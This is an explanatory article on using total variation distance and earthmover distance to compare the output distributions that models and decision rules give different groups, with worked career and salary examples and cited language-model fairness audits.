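# Total variation distance and earthmover distance for comparing groups' outputs

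## What is being compared when two groups' outputs are compared?

Total variation distance and earthmover distance each give a single number for how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Earthmover distance, also called Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness, meaning whether automated systems treat groups of people differently, use both to compare what a model, scoring system or decision rule produces for two groups, such as women and men or older and younger applicants.

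A language model usually picks its words at random, according to probabilities that it computes, so each prompt has a distribution of possible answers, even though a person who asks a chatbot for career advice sees only one. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), an audit of language models on résumés that differ only in identity cues, tested how much this matters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each prompt with a list of five jobs. The audit measured the overlap between two lists as the number of titles on both divided by the number of different titles on the two together. The overlap averaged 0.517 between two answers to the identical prompt and 0.527 between the male and female versions of the same résumé. One man's list and one woman's therefore differed about as much as two answers to one prompt. The check covers one model and eight résumés, so it is thin evidence about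 other systems, but it is good evidence that single answers are the wrong thing to compare.

The right thing is the output distribution, the probabilities with which a system gives each possible output to members of a group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, treat a decision rule as a mapping that assigns to each person x a distribution μ_x over outcomes. The distribution for a group S is then the average over its members:

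μ_S(a) = average of μ_x(a) over all x in S.

Suppose half of a group has studied biology, and a model recommends nursing to those people with probability 0.7 and to the rest with probability 0.1. The group's probability for nursing is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, although no member of the group has a probability of 0.40. Averaging discards the differences within the group.

### Categories, ranks and numbers

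Two invented examples will serve throughout. In the first, a career-advice model recommends one of four occupations, with these probabilities:

| Recommended career | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Engineering | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Teaching | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Law | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the second example, a model suggests a salary to ask for. It suggests 60, 70, 80 or 90 thousand dollars to group 1 and 55, 65, 80 or 85 thousand to group 2, with each amount having probability one quarter within its group.

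The career gaps are small compared with some that researchers have measured. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, gave "engineer" as the occupation in 95.2% of its responses for men. For women, its answers were spread across teacher (24.4%), engineer (22.2%) and executive (21.4%). Not all such gaps match stereotypes. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), the open model Apertus-8B completed a sentence about a new graduate who "wants to become a", and the graduate's name was varied. The model gave "nurse" and "teacher" high probability for female names, but "lawyer" also leaned towards female names, by 60.2% to 39.8%.

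Careers are a nominal output, meaning their categories have no order, so the difference in means between two groups is undefined. Numbering the careers from 1 to 4 in the order of the table gives averages of 2.15 for group 1 and 2.35 for group 2. Numbering them alphabetically gives 2.70 and 2.30, so group 1 now has the higher average even though the model has not changed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) sorted measurements into four scales and asked which statistics remain valid for each after a harmless relabelling. He concluded that nominal data support counts and the most common category, but not a mean.

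An ordinal output has ordered categories with no fixed spacing, such as the urgency levels a hospital assigns to emergency patients. Medians and percentiles make sense here, but strictly a mean does not, because the step from the first level to the second need not equal the step from the fourth to the fifth. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with useful results, and he warned only that such averages go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. "Numerical output" covers his remaining two scales, interval and ratio, which both have meaningful differences between values. For example, the gap between salaries of 60 and 70 thousand dollars is the same as the gap between 80 and 90 thousand.

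One system can produce several kinds of output at once. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four language models for a target salary (numerical) and a ranking of 25 negotiable terms of employment (ordinal). All four models suggested lower salaries for female candidates. They also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, which a comparison of salaries alone would have missed.

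In the salary example, the mean is 75 thousand dollars for group 1 and 71.25 thousand for group 2, a difference of 3.75 thousand. Suppose a third group receives 45, 65, 85 and 105 thousand with equal probability. Its mean is also 75 thousand, but its lowest suggestion is 15 thousand dollars lower than group 1's and its highest is 15 thousand higher. Groups can therefore differ in spread even when their means are equal. Born and colleagues found that the models set higher targets for men and also advised them to negotiate over a wider range. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance from the bottom to the top of the range was 60,596 dollars for men and 53,704 for women.

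*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports a standard deviation beside the mean for salary advice to different personas. This helps, but two groups can match on both and still receive different distributions of advice. A group told 63.8 thousand dollars half the time and 86.2 thousand the other half would have the same mean and standard deviation (about 11.2 thousand) as group 1, but it would never be told 90 thousand, which group 1 is told a quarter of the time.

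### Cumulative distributions, selection rates and parity

When outputs can be ordered, the cumulative distribution function (CDF) keeps all of this information. For each value, it gives the probability of an output at or below that value. At 65 thousand dollars, the CDF is 0.25 for group 1, where only the 60 thousand suggestion is that low, and 0.50 for group 2, where two suggestions are.

When a decision comes from a cut-off on a score, a group's CDF gives its selection rate, the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) governs software that screens job applicants. Under it, an auditor divides the number selected by the number who applied, so 40 interviews for 100 Hispanic women make a selection rate of 40%. The rule treats assignment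 to a class in the same way, so nominal outputs also have selection rates. In the career example, the rate for engineering is 20% in group 1 and 35% in group 2. For scores, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, write the selection rate at cut-off s as 1 − F(s), where F is the group's CDF. If any salary suggestion above 65 thousand dollars counts as favourable, the two groups' rates are 75% and 50%. If the cut-off is 70 thousand dollars, both are 50%.

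Statistical parity is the condition that two groups have the same output distribution. For a yes/no decision, this means that both groups have the same probability of the positive outcome (*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, 2020), so a lender that approves 30% of each group satisfies it. The condition is also called demographic parity, independence and equal acceptance rate, among other names listed in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020). Exact equality is rare in practice (neither running example has it), so Dwork and colleagues define parity up to a bias ε, meaning that the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at most ε.

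Besides equal chances, parity has the advantage that a person's outcome reveals nothing about which group the person belongs to, because the two distributions are identical. The career model lacks parity, so if the groups are of equal size, someone to whom it recommended engineering belongs to group 2 with probability 0.35/0.55, or about 64%. Dwork and colleagues state a version of this property for approximate parity, but that version can fail for rare outcomes. If one group sees a certain advertisement 1% of the time and the other never does, the two distributions may differ by only 0.01, yet everyone who saw the advertisement must come from the first group.

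### Changing the label or comparing real people

An auditor can obtain the two distributions by taking one set of inputs and changing only the group label, or by collecting the outputs that two real populations receive from their own, differing inputs. The distance is calculated the same way in both cases, but its meaning differs.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assign urgency to emergency patients, is a careful instance of label-swapping. Each test case is a short written patient record. The researchers changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from what they changed. However, a name conveys more than gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex difference that survived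 statistical correction, and the one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. *EQUITRIAGE* addresses this with three further tests on each of 9,346 pairs of records for two models. One changes the gender and pronouns but keeps the name. Another replaces a name with one from the same gender and racial group ("Keisha" with "Aaliyah") to measure how much names matter by themselves.

Label-swapping also misses any sign of group membership other than the label. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, argue that people reveal their identity through how they write. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, put each one before the same fixed questions, and compared the answers by the demographic group of the conversation's author. The two models they tested suggested higher salaries to women than to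 men for the same job details. Born and colleagues, who changed only names and pronouns in their larger study, found the opposite in all four of their models. The two results need not conflict, because the models and prompts differ and the designs measure different things. A name swap isolates the effect of the name, while a real conversation also reflects everything else that goes with its author, probably including what the author chose to talk about.

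Comparisons of full, real populations also pick up other differences between the groups, such as what they talk about. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares how companion chatbots respond to subgroups of their actual users, and on Character.AI and Replika the content of the conversation changed the responses more than the users' demographics did. In the biology example, the whole difference between the groups comes from how many people in each have studied biology. The model recommends nursing with probability 0.7 to people who have studied biology and 0.1 to others. If half of group 1 and a quarter of group 2 have studied it, the group probabilities are 0.40 and 0.25, the nursing figures in the table. The model never uses the group label, so a label-swap test would find no difference.

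### A difference is not yet an injustice

Whether that nursing gap is unfair depends on facts that neither distance takes as input, such as why fewer people in group 2 studied biology and whether biology ought to count. Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau Schufa, speak of "disparity" measures instead of "fairness" measures because even a large gap may have a justification. They add that a perfectly accurate predictor violates parity if the true outcome differs in frequency between groups. Born and colleagues argue that an accurate gap can still be discriminatory, because even if women on average do value flexible hours more, it is discrimination to apply that average to a woman who has said nothing about her preferences.

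A distance of zero does not guarantee fair treatment either. Dwork and colleagues give three cases in which parity holds but the treatment is plainly unfair.

In the first example, a minority group's most talented students go into engineering and its weaker students go into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer that wants talent and knows only the majority's habits recruits from finance. It can hire the same share of each group and still pick the wrong people from the minority, because it ignores group membership.

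In the second, a firm acts in bad faith, deliberately selecting unqualified members of a group to build a record that justifies rejecting the group later. *Machine learning fairness notions* gives a hiring example in which a firm selects men carefully and women at random, at equal rates, so the women hired perform worse on average. Careless firms can produce a similar record by interviewing enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit without looking for the best ones.

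In the third example, an advertiser shows a product to one tenth of each group, but picks people likely to want it from one group and people very unlikely to want it from the other. Exposure satisfies parity, but almost all the clicks come from the first group. An auditor would measure a distance of zero between the groups' exposure and a positive distance between their clicks.

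## What does total variation distance measure?

Careers have no order, so the obvious way to compare two groups' recommendations is to go career by career, take the gap in probability for each one and add up the gaps. Total variation distance (TV) does this and then halves the total. If P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that members of groups 1 and 2 receive output a, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over all outputs a, of |P(a) − Q(a)|.

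In the career example, the gaps are 0.15 for nursing, 0.15 for engineering, 0.05 for teaching and 0.05 for law. They add up to 0.40, and TV is half of that, 0.20. Each group's probabilities sum to 1, so group 1's total excess on some careers equals its total shortfall on others, and halving avoids counting the same amount twice. TV ranges from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 when the two groups never receive the same output.

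This must equal TV as it was first defined, the largest gap between the two groups' probabilities for any set of outcomes, such as "engineering or law". The set with the largest gap contains the careers that group 1 receives more often, nursing and teaching. Group 1 receives one of these with probability 0.65 and group 2 with probability 0.45, a gap of 0.20. Adding engineering or law would shrink the gap because group 2 receives those more often, and dropping nursing or teaching would shrink it because group 1 receives those more often. The probability of engineering or law is 0.35 for group 1 and 0.55 for group 2, which is the same gap in the opposite direction. The two gaps are equal and add up to the whole sum of 0.40, so each is half of it. The same argument works for any probabilities, so the two definitions always agree.

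For a yes/no decision, TV is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. If a lender approves 30% of one group and 45% of the other, the TV is 0.15.

Economists who study how men and women divide across occupations have used the same formula for decades, calling it the index of dissimilarity. Kujundzic and Pieters (2025), in *Consistent Segregation Metrics*, credit it to Duncan and Duncan (1955) and describe it as the share of women who work in "female" occupations minus the share of men who do, where a female occupation is one in which women are overrepresented. This is the set-of-outcomes definition, with the occupations people hold in place of the careers a model recommends.

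### Matching recommendations and guessing groups

TV also measures how closely the two groups' recommendations could match. If each member of group 1 is paired with a member of group 2, careers can be assigned so that each group keeps its own probabilities but the two people in a pair receive the same career as often as possible. For each career, the share of pairs that can match is at most the smaller of the two groups' probabilities. These smaller probabilities are 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, so 80% of pairs can match. In the other 20%, the member of group 1 receives nursing or teaching and the member of group 2 receives engineering or law. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) states the general property that TV is the smallest probability with which two paired draws, one from each distribution, can differ.

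How often the two careers differ depends on how the draws are paired. If the model draws them independently, they differ 75% of the time, but two independent draws for members of group 1 alone differ 71.5% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the model's own randomness, which TV leaves out. TV is the smallest share of group 2's recommendations that would have to change for the group to have group 1's distribution, here one in five.

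Total variation distance also measures how well an observer can tell the groups apart from a single output. Suppose the observer sees one recommendation, knows both groups' probabilities and must guess the recipient's group, when the groups are equally likely beforehand. The best strategy is to name whichever group receives that career more often. This is right for 65% of group 1 (those told nursing or teaching) and 55% of group 2 (those told engineering or law), or 60% overall. In general, the best strategy is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) gives as the upper limit for any strategy. By Le Cam's lemma, an equivalent statement that appears in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024), the two error rates of any guessing rule add up to at least 1 − TV. In the example they are 35% and 45%, which add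 up to exactly 0.80.

The 60% figure depends on the groups being equally likely. If nine recipients in ten belong to group 2, an observer who always guesses group 2 is right 90% of the time, and none of the four careers is strong enough evidence to change the guess.

The figure is also an average over outputs, so a small TV limits how often outputs reveal group membership, but not how much a single output can reveal. The rarely shown advertisement described earlier identifies everyone who sees it, yet the observer's overall success can be as low as 50.5%, barely above chance.

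### Payoffs and later decisions

People usually care more about an output's consequences than about the output itself. If each output a has a payoff f(a) between 0 and B, the two groups' average payoffs differ by at most B × TV. The difference is the sum of f(a) × (Q(a) − P(a)) over all outputs. In the career example, engineering and law can add at most B × 0.20 to group 2's lead, if both have the full payoff B, while nursing and teaching can only reduce it.

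Suppose nursing leads to a salary of 80 thousand dollars, engineering 100 thousand, teaching 60 thousand and law 120 thousand. The average salary is then 85 thousand for group 1 and 91 thousand for group 2, a difference of 6 thousand. With B = 120 thousand, the guarantee is that the difference is at most 24 thousand. Subtracting 60 thousand from every salary leaves the difference unchanged, so we can replace B with the width of the salary range, 60 thousand. Multiplying that by the total variation distance of 0.20 lowers the bound to 12 thousand. The difference would reach this bound if engineering and law both paid 120 thousand and nursing and teaching both paid 60 thousand.

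This guarantee covers every payoff within the range, so it is useful to an auditor who does not know what people will do with the advice. Gibbs and Su list it as another definition of TV, namely half the largest gap in averages that any function with values between −1 and 1 can produce. The guarantee weakens as the range widens, so if a rare output is worth a million dollars, a TV of 0.01 still permits an average gap of 10,000 dollars.

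The same reasoning applies to later decisions based on the outputs. Suppose a recruiter decides whom to interview after seeing only the recommended career, perhaps tossing a coin in doubtful cases. Each career then has some probability of an invitation, which is a payoff with B = 1, so the two groups' invitation rates differ by at most TV. If the later step has more than two possible results, the same argument works for every set of results. Processing the outputs therefore cannot increase TV, even if the processing is random. Dwork and colleagues rely on this property to ensure that a classifier that meets their fairness condition still meets it after a company further processes the classifier's outputs.

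Processing the outputs can lower TV, sometimes to zero. Suppose an auditor sorts the four careers into those that need a science degree (nursing and engineering) and those that do not. Both groups have a probability of 0.60 for the first category, so TV between the sorted outputs is zero, although women and men, say, might be going to quite different jobs within that category. If the auditor instead groups nursing with teaching and engineering with law, TV stays at the full 0.20. The auditor's choice of categories therefore determines how much of the difference can show up.

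Researchers studying free text cannot list every possible output, so they reduce each one to a few attributes. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, attached a user's photograph to a request for a story about an imaginary person. They then used a second language model to extract the character's occupation, personality and similar traits, and scored group differences in these traits with TV. The distance between the full stories is at least as large as the distance between the extracted occupations, because the stories may also differ in plot, tone or vocabulary. A low score on extracted attributes is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks.

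The guarantee applies only when the later step uses the outputs alone. A recruiter who also sees the applicant's name can treat two people with the same recommended career differently, and the TV distance between the recommendations does not limit that difference.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) turns these properties into a training method. A data owner wants to sell a processed version of people's records to companies whose aims it does not know, while making sure that no company can use it to treat two groups very differently. One network (the adversary) is trained to guess each person's group from the processed record, and another is trained to process the records so that the guess fails. The adversary's score is the share of group 1 it identifies correctly, plus the share of group 2, minus 1. For the career example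 this would be 0.65 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.20, which is TV. Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's score is at least as large as the gap in selection rates of any yes/no classifier that uses the processed records. This is because a classifier that selects one group more often than the other can itself be used to guess the group, so the best adversary must score at least as high.

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) derives the same limit from the lowest achievable average of the two error rates. In the career example that average is 0.40, so the limit is again 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20. Both results concern the best possible guesser, and a trained network may do worse. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a weak adversary would lead the owner to underestimate the unfairness a hostile company could achieve.

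### What the number leaves out

TV doesn't account for how far apart outputs are. In the salary example, 80 thousand dollars is the only suggestion both groups receive, so TV is 0.75. If group 2's other three suggestions were each one dollar away from group 1's, TV would still be 0.75. This is fine for careers, but for salaries or ratings it discards most of the relevant information. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares language models with groups of people who rate how offensive a text is on a five-point scale. It uses earthmover distance so that a disagreement of four points counts for more than a disagreement of one.

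TV also has no direction. Swapping the two groups leaves it at 0.20, so you can't tell from TV alone whether women or men hear more about engineering. A report also needs to include the signed gap for each career.

TVs from different settings can also be hard to compare. Kujundzic and Pieters construct a labour market with two occupations, C and D, in which 60 of 70 women and 30 of 100 men work in D, so TV is 0.56. They then triple the number of women, double the number of men, halve the size of C and double the size of D. TV falls to 0.33, but the odds ratio, which measures how strongly gender and occupation are associated, stays the same. They regard this as a defect when the aim is to compare countries, and propose rescaling the tables to common totals first. For the outputs of a single system, the unadjusted TV still correctly measures the share of outputs that would have to change, which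 is smaller in the second market. But an auditor who finds that TV fell between two versions of a model should check whether the model has merely begun to recommend one career to nearly everyone.

Gibbs and Su point out that some authors, such as Tierney (1996), define TV as twice the value used here. On that scale, the career example scores 0.40 and the maximum is 2.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, an auditor can summarize the comparisons in one number by calculating TV for every pair and reporting the largest. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does the equivalent for gaps in decision rates, with groups such as Black men, white men, Black women and white women. The guarantees above then apply to every pair. If the largest TV is 0.20, no two groups can differ by more than 0.20 in the probability of any set of outputs. However, ten groups make 45 pairs,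 and the pair with the largest TV in a limited sample may not be the pair with the largest true TV.

The alternative is to measure each group against a pooled distribution and average the results. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 models that take speech as input, to compare the answers they give speakers of different genders and accents. The pooled distribution is the plain average of the groups' distributions. Because each group is part of the pool, its distance from the pool cannot reach 1, so *VIBE* divides the average distance by 1 − 1/(number of groups) and multiplies by 100 to get a score from 0 to 100.

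For two groups, this score is 100 times the TV between them. The highest score in the study was 46, for the hobbies that one model, DeSTA, suggested to female and male speakers. A TV of 0.46 means the distributions overlap by 54%, although Lin and colleagues write that such distributions barely overlap.

With many groups, the average TV from the pool can be small even when one group is treated differently. Suppose nine groups all receive group 1's career probabilities and a tenth receives group 2's. The largest pairwise TV is still 0.20. The tenth group is 0.18 from the pool and the other nine are each 0.02 from it, so the average is 0.036, or 4 on the scale of Lin and colleagues.

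Weighting the groups by size makes this worse for small minorities. If the group treated differently is 1% of the population and everyone else receives group 1's probabilities, the weighted average distance to the pool is about 0.004. Del Río and Alonso-Villar (2020), in *On Measuring Segregation in a Multigroup Context*, recommend a separate figure for each group, partly because uneven treatment of a small group barely changes an overall index. They also show that a group's largest possible distance from the pool is 1 minus its share of the population, which is 0.99 for a group of 1% but only 0.20 for a group of 80%. Dividing a group's distance by that maximum puts groups of different sizes on the same scale and gives the TV between the group and everyone else.

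Distances between groups and distances from the pool constrain each other. TV obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If every group is within 0.05 of the pool, no two groups can be more than 0.10 apart. An average distance of 0.05 doesn't guarantee this, so an auditor who prefers the pooled comparison should report the largest distance from the pool as well as the average.

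## What does earthmover distance measure, and what is a transport plan?

Unlike total variation distance, earthmover distance (W1) depends on how far apart the outputs are. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, describe one distribution as earth spread over a space and the other as holes in that space. Moving one unit of earth one unit of distance takes one unit of work, and the earthmover distance is the least work needed to fill the holes. In the salary example, the space is a line marked in thousands of dollars. Group 1 has a quarter of the earth at each of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and group 2 has holes of the same size at 55, 65, 80 and 85.

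### Transport plans

A transport plan, or coupling, is a table that shows how much probability moves from each output of group 1 to each output of group 2. The table below pairs group 1's lowest salary with group 2's lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.

| Group 1's salary | to 55 | to 65 | to 80 | to 85 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
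| 70 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column total | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The rows must sum to group 1's probabilities, because all the earth must be moved, and the columns must sum to group 2's, because every hole must be filled exactly. The average distance a plan moves the earth is the sum of each entry times the distance it travels. Here the moves are 5, 5, 0 and 5 thousand dollars, each with probability 0.25, so the average is 3.75 thousand dollars.

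Other tables have the same totals but a larger average move. Sending 60 to 65 and 70 to 55, and leaving the rest as above, gives moves of 5, 15, 0 and 5 thousand, which average 6.25 thousand. Putting 0.0625 in all sixteen cells is also a valid plan. Its average move is 13.75 thousand, the average gap between two suggestions drawn independently, one from each group. The pairing of careers that gave 80% of pairs the same recommendation was also a transport plan, with each pair counted only as the same or different.

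Earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Write π(x, y) for the probability that moves from x to y, and d(x, y) for the ground distance, the distance assumed between two single outputs. Then

W1(P, Q) = the smallest possible sum, over all x and y, of π(x, y) × d(x, y),

where no π(x, y) is negative, the entries in row x sum to P(x), and the entries in column y sum to Q(y). This is a linear program, meaning that the cost and the conditions only multiply the unknowns by fixed numbers and add them up. Standard software solves such problems exactly. The salary example has 16 unknowns, and two groups with 100 possible outputs each would have 10,000. Even so, Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, shows that some cheapest plan has at most n + m − 1 nonzero entries for n outputs in one group and m in the other, which is 199 out of the 10,000.

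The salary example is small enough to solve by hand. Any valid plan gives an upper bound on the distance, as explained in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018), so W1 is at most 3.75 thousand dollars. Rubner and colleagues give a lower bound, the distance between the two means. The means are 75 and 71.25 thousand, so every plan has to lower the average by 3.75 thousand, which requires moving probability at least that far on average. The two bounds are equal, so W1 is exactly 3.75 thousand dollars.

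The two piles must have the same total. Rubner and colleagues also define a version for unequal piles, in which the surplus stays where it is and adds nothing to the distance. This version can mislead an auditor who enters raw counts. Suppose a model suggests 70 thousand to each of 100 women, while for 200 men it suggests 70 thousand to half of them and 90 thousand to the other half. With counts, the 100 women match the 100 men who were given 70 thousand, so the distance is zero. With shares, half of the probability has to move 20 thousand, so the distance is 10 thousand.

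### Where the names come from

In 1781, Gaspard Monge posed the problem of moving a pile of earth into a pit of equal volume. Leonid Kantorovich generalized it in a 1942 note by allowing the contents of one place to go to several destinations. According to Vershik's *Kantorovich metric*, he came to the problem through production planning and made the connection to Monge only afterwards. The same work led him to linear programming and a share of the 1975 Nobel prize in economics. In the late 1950s, he and Gennadii Rubinshtein related the distance to Lipschitz functions, whose values change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. The name "Wasserstein distance" spread after Roland Dobrushin referred in 1970 to earlier work by Leonid Vaserstein. De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, reprint a note in which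 Cédric Villani calls that name "very questionable", partly because Gini and Kantorovich worked with the distance before Vaserstein. In computer vision, Peleg, Werman and Rom used the distance in 1989 to compare grey-scale images, and Rubner and colleagues adopted the name "earth mover's distance" at Jorge Stolfi's suggestion.

### Why sorting is enough on a line

When outputs are numbers, two formulas give W1 without any search through plans. Gibbs and Su list them side by side:

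W1 = the average, over all ranks u from 0 to 1, of the gap between the two groups' outputs at rank u

W1 = the area between the two groups' CDFs.

The output at rank u, also called a quantile, is the lowest value such that at least a share u of the group is at or below it. In the salary example, the gap between the groups is 5 thousand in the lowest quarter of ranks (60 against 55), 5 in the next quarter, 0 in the next and 5 in the top quarter, so the average gap is 3.75 thousand. Group 2's CDF is 0.25 above group 1's from 55 to 60, from 65 to 70 and from 85 to 90, and the CDFs are equal elsewhere, so the area between them is 3 × 0.25 × 5 = 3.75.

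The rank formula holds because no other pairing has a lower transport cost than pairing the values in sorted order. In the plan with a cost of 6.25 thousand, group 1's lower salary (60) goes to group 2's higher one (65), while 70 goes to 55. Swapping the two destinations reduces the total distance from 5 + 15 = 20 thousand dollars to 5 + 5 = 10 thousand. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (Kamenetsky, 2026) gives a short proof that such a swap never raises the cost, for any four values. Repeated swaps therefore turn any plan into the sorted one without raising its cost.

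The area formula holds because, at every point t on the line, a plan has to carry at least as much probability past t as the gap between the CDFs at t. For example, group 1 has no probability at or below 57 thousand dollars and group 2 has 0.25, so every plan has to carry at least 0.25 past that point. The gap at t is also the gap in selection rates at a cut-off of t. Adding up the gaps along the line gives the area between the CDFs, so no plan can have a smaller average distance. The sorted plan's average distance equals this area because the plan never carries probability past the same point in both directions. De Angelis and Gray's proof similarly calculates the average distance between paired values by adding up, over all t, the probability that t lies between them.

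De Angelis and Gray also show that W1 equals the gap in means when one group is at least as high as the other at every rank. This is true in the salary example, where both are 3.75 thousand. The third group, which receives 45, 65, 85 or 105 thousand, has the same mean as group 1, but the gaps at matching ranks are 15, 5, 5 and 15 thousand, so W1 is 10 thousand. Comparing W1 with the gap in means is therefore a quick way to check whether the disadvantage runs in the same direction at every rank.

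Sorting also works when the outputs have unequal probabilities. Peyré describes a single pass from the lowest values upwards, which assigns each output to the lowest value in the other group that still has room. Take the group that hears 63.8 thousand half the time and 86.2 thousand the other half, which matched group 1 on both mean and standard deviation. Group 1's 60 and 70 both go to 63.8, and its 80 and 90 both go to 86.2. The moves are 3.8, 6.2, 6.2 and 3.8 thousand, so W1 is their average, 5 thousand.

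Whether the sorting shortcut works depends on how the ground distance grows. An auditor might decide that all gaps above 10 thousand dollars are equally bad and cap the distance there. Suppose one group hears 60 or 70 thousand and another hears 70 or 80 thousand, with equal probability. The sorted plan moves everyone by 10 thousand. Sending 60 to 80 and leaving 70 in place gives an average distance of only 5 thousand, because the cap counts the long move as 10 thousand. Peyré notes that when the penalty for a move grows more and more slowly with distance, one long and one short move can have a lower total penalty than two medium ones. In that case the auditor needs a different algorithm.

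### Reading the plan

The transport plan shows the direction of each change, which the distance of 3.75 does not. To give group 2 the same distribution as group 1, the model would have to raise the suggestions of 55, 65 and 85 by 5 thousand each and leave 80 as it is. For the third group, it would have to raise the two lowest suggestions by 15 and 5 thousand and lower the two highest by the same amounts. An auditor can see from this that the third group's suggestions are more spread out than group 1's, and that a flat raise would not fix the problem.

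More than one plan can have the smallest average move. Without the cap, there are two best plans for matching the group that hears 60 or 70 thousand to the group that hears 70 or 80 thousand. One moves both salaries up by 10 thousand, and the other moves 60 up by 20 thousand and leaves 70 in place. Both move salaries by 10 thousand on average. Peyré calls this book-shifting, because a row of books can be shifted along a shelf either by nudging each book or by carrying the end book to the other side. A solver may return either plan, and the two suggest different remedies. The gaps at matching ranks are the same under both plans, so they are safer to report.

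The other caution is that a transport plan pairs outputs without regard to who received them. If a plan pairs a woman's 55 thousand with a man's 60 thousand, it doesn't follow that she would have been told 60 thousand as a man. Audits that swap labels, such as *EQUITRIAGE*, do provide this information, because each record appears with both labels. Suppose a model suggests 60 thousand for record A as a man and 70 thousand as a woman, and does the opposite for record B. Men and women then have identical distributions and W1 is zero, yet the label changes every suggestion by 10 thousand. Pairing by record is a valid transport plan, so the average absolute change per record can't be smaller than W1. It can be much larger, partly because of the model's randomness. An auditor with paired data should report both figures, along with the average absolute change between two answers to the same unaltered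 record.

### Several outputs at once

Sorting no longer works when each answer has more than one part. Rubner and colleagues explain that the cumulative formula requires an order that can compare any two outputs, and points in two dimensions have no such order. For example, an offer of $80,000 with no remote days is neither above nor below an offer of $70,000 with three remote days.

Comparing the parts of the outputs separately can miss the difference between the groups entirely. Suppose half of group A is told to ask for 70 thousand dollars and no remote days, and the other half for 80 thousand and three days. Half of group B is told 70 thousand with three days, and the other half 80 thousand with none. The groups have the same distribution of salaries and the same distribution of remote days, so both separate distances are zero. But the higher salary comes with three remote days in group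 A and none in group B. To measure this difference, the auditor has to choose an exchange rate between salary and remote days. If one remote day counts as 2 thousand dollars, the best plan changes only the remote days, and W1 is 6 thousand dollars. Changing only the salaries would give 10 thousand. With a handful of outputs one can find the best plan by inspection, but with many it takes a solver.

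The drawback is computing time. On a small machine with two processor cores, Kamenetsky matched a million points per group on a line in 0.11 seconds. In two dimensions, the exact solver took 0.01 seconds for 500 points per group and 11.5 seconds for 8,000, so sixteen times as many points took about a thousand times as long. Most audits are small enough for the exact solver. For larger ones, the common approximation is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which spreads each output's probability thinly over many destinations. The resulting table is still a valid plan, so the distance computed from it is never below the true distance. In one of Kamenetsky's tests with 500 points, it was 5.4% too high. The excess matters most when the groups are close, since even two identical groups get a distance above zero. Sliced optimal transport, the subject of *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025), returns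 to the easier one-dimensional case by projecting the points onto many lines, sorting them on each and averaging the results.

### Wasserstein-2

Wasserstein-2 (W2) squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end. In the salary example, the squared moves are 25, 25, 0 and 25, which average 18.75, so W2 is about 4.33 thousand dollars, against a W1 of 3.75 thousand. Comparing group 1 with a group that hears 45, 70, 80 or 90 thousand involves only one move, of 15 thousand for the lowest quarter. W1 is again 3.75 thousand, but W2 is 7.5 thousand, because squaring gives one long move more weight than three short ones with the same total.

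Most uses of W2 in fairness work concern numerical predictions. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), a method for training predictors on tabular data, measures parity by the W2 distance between two groups' predicted values. The main reason for choosing W2 is that, when accuracy means squared error, moving all groups to their W2 barycenter, a kind of average distribution, gives them the same distribution with the least loss of accuracy. On a line, the barycenter averages the groups' outputs rank by rank. If groups 1 and 2 are the same size, their barycenter consists of 57.5, 67.5, 80 and 87.5 thousand. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also builds on W2 barycenters. Vershik considers the original distance more physically meaningful and W2 far more convenient to work with.

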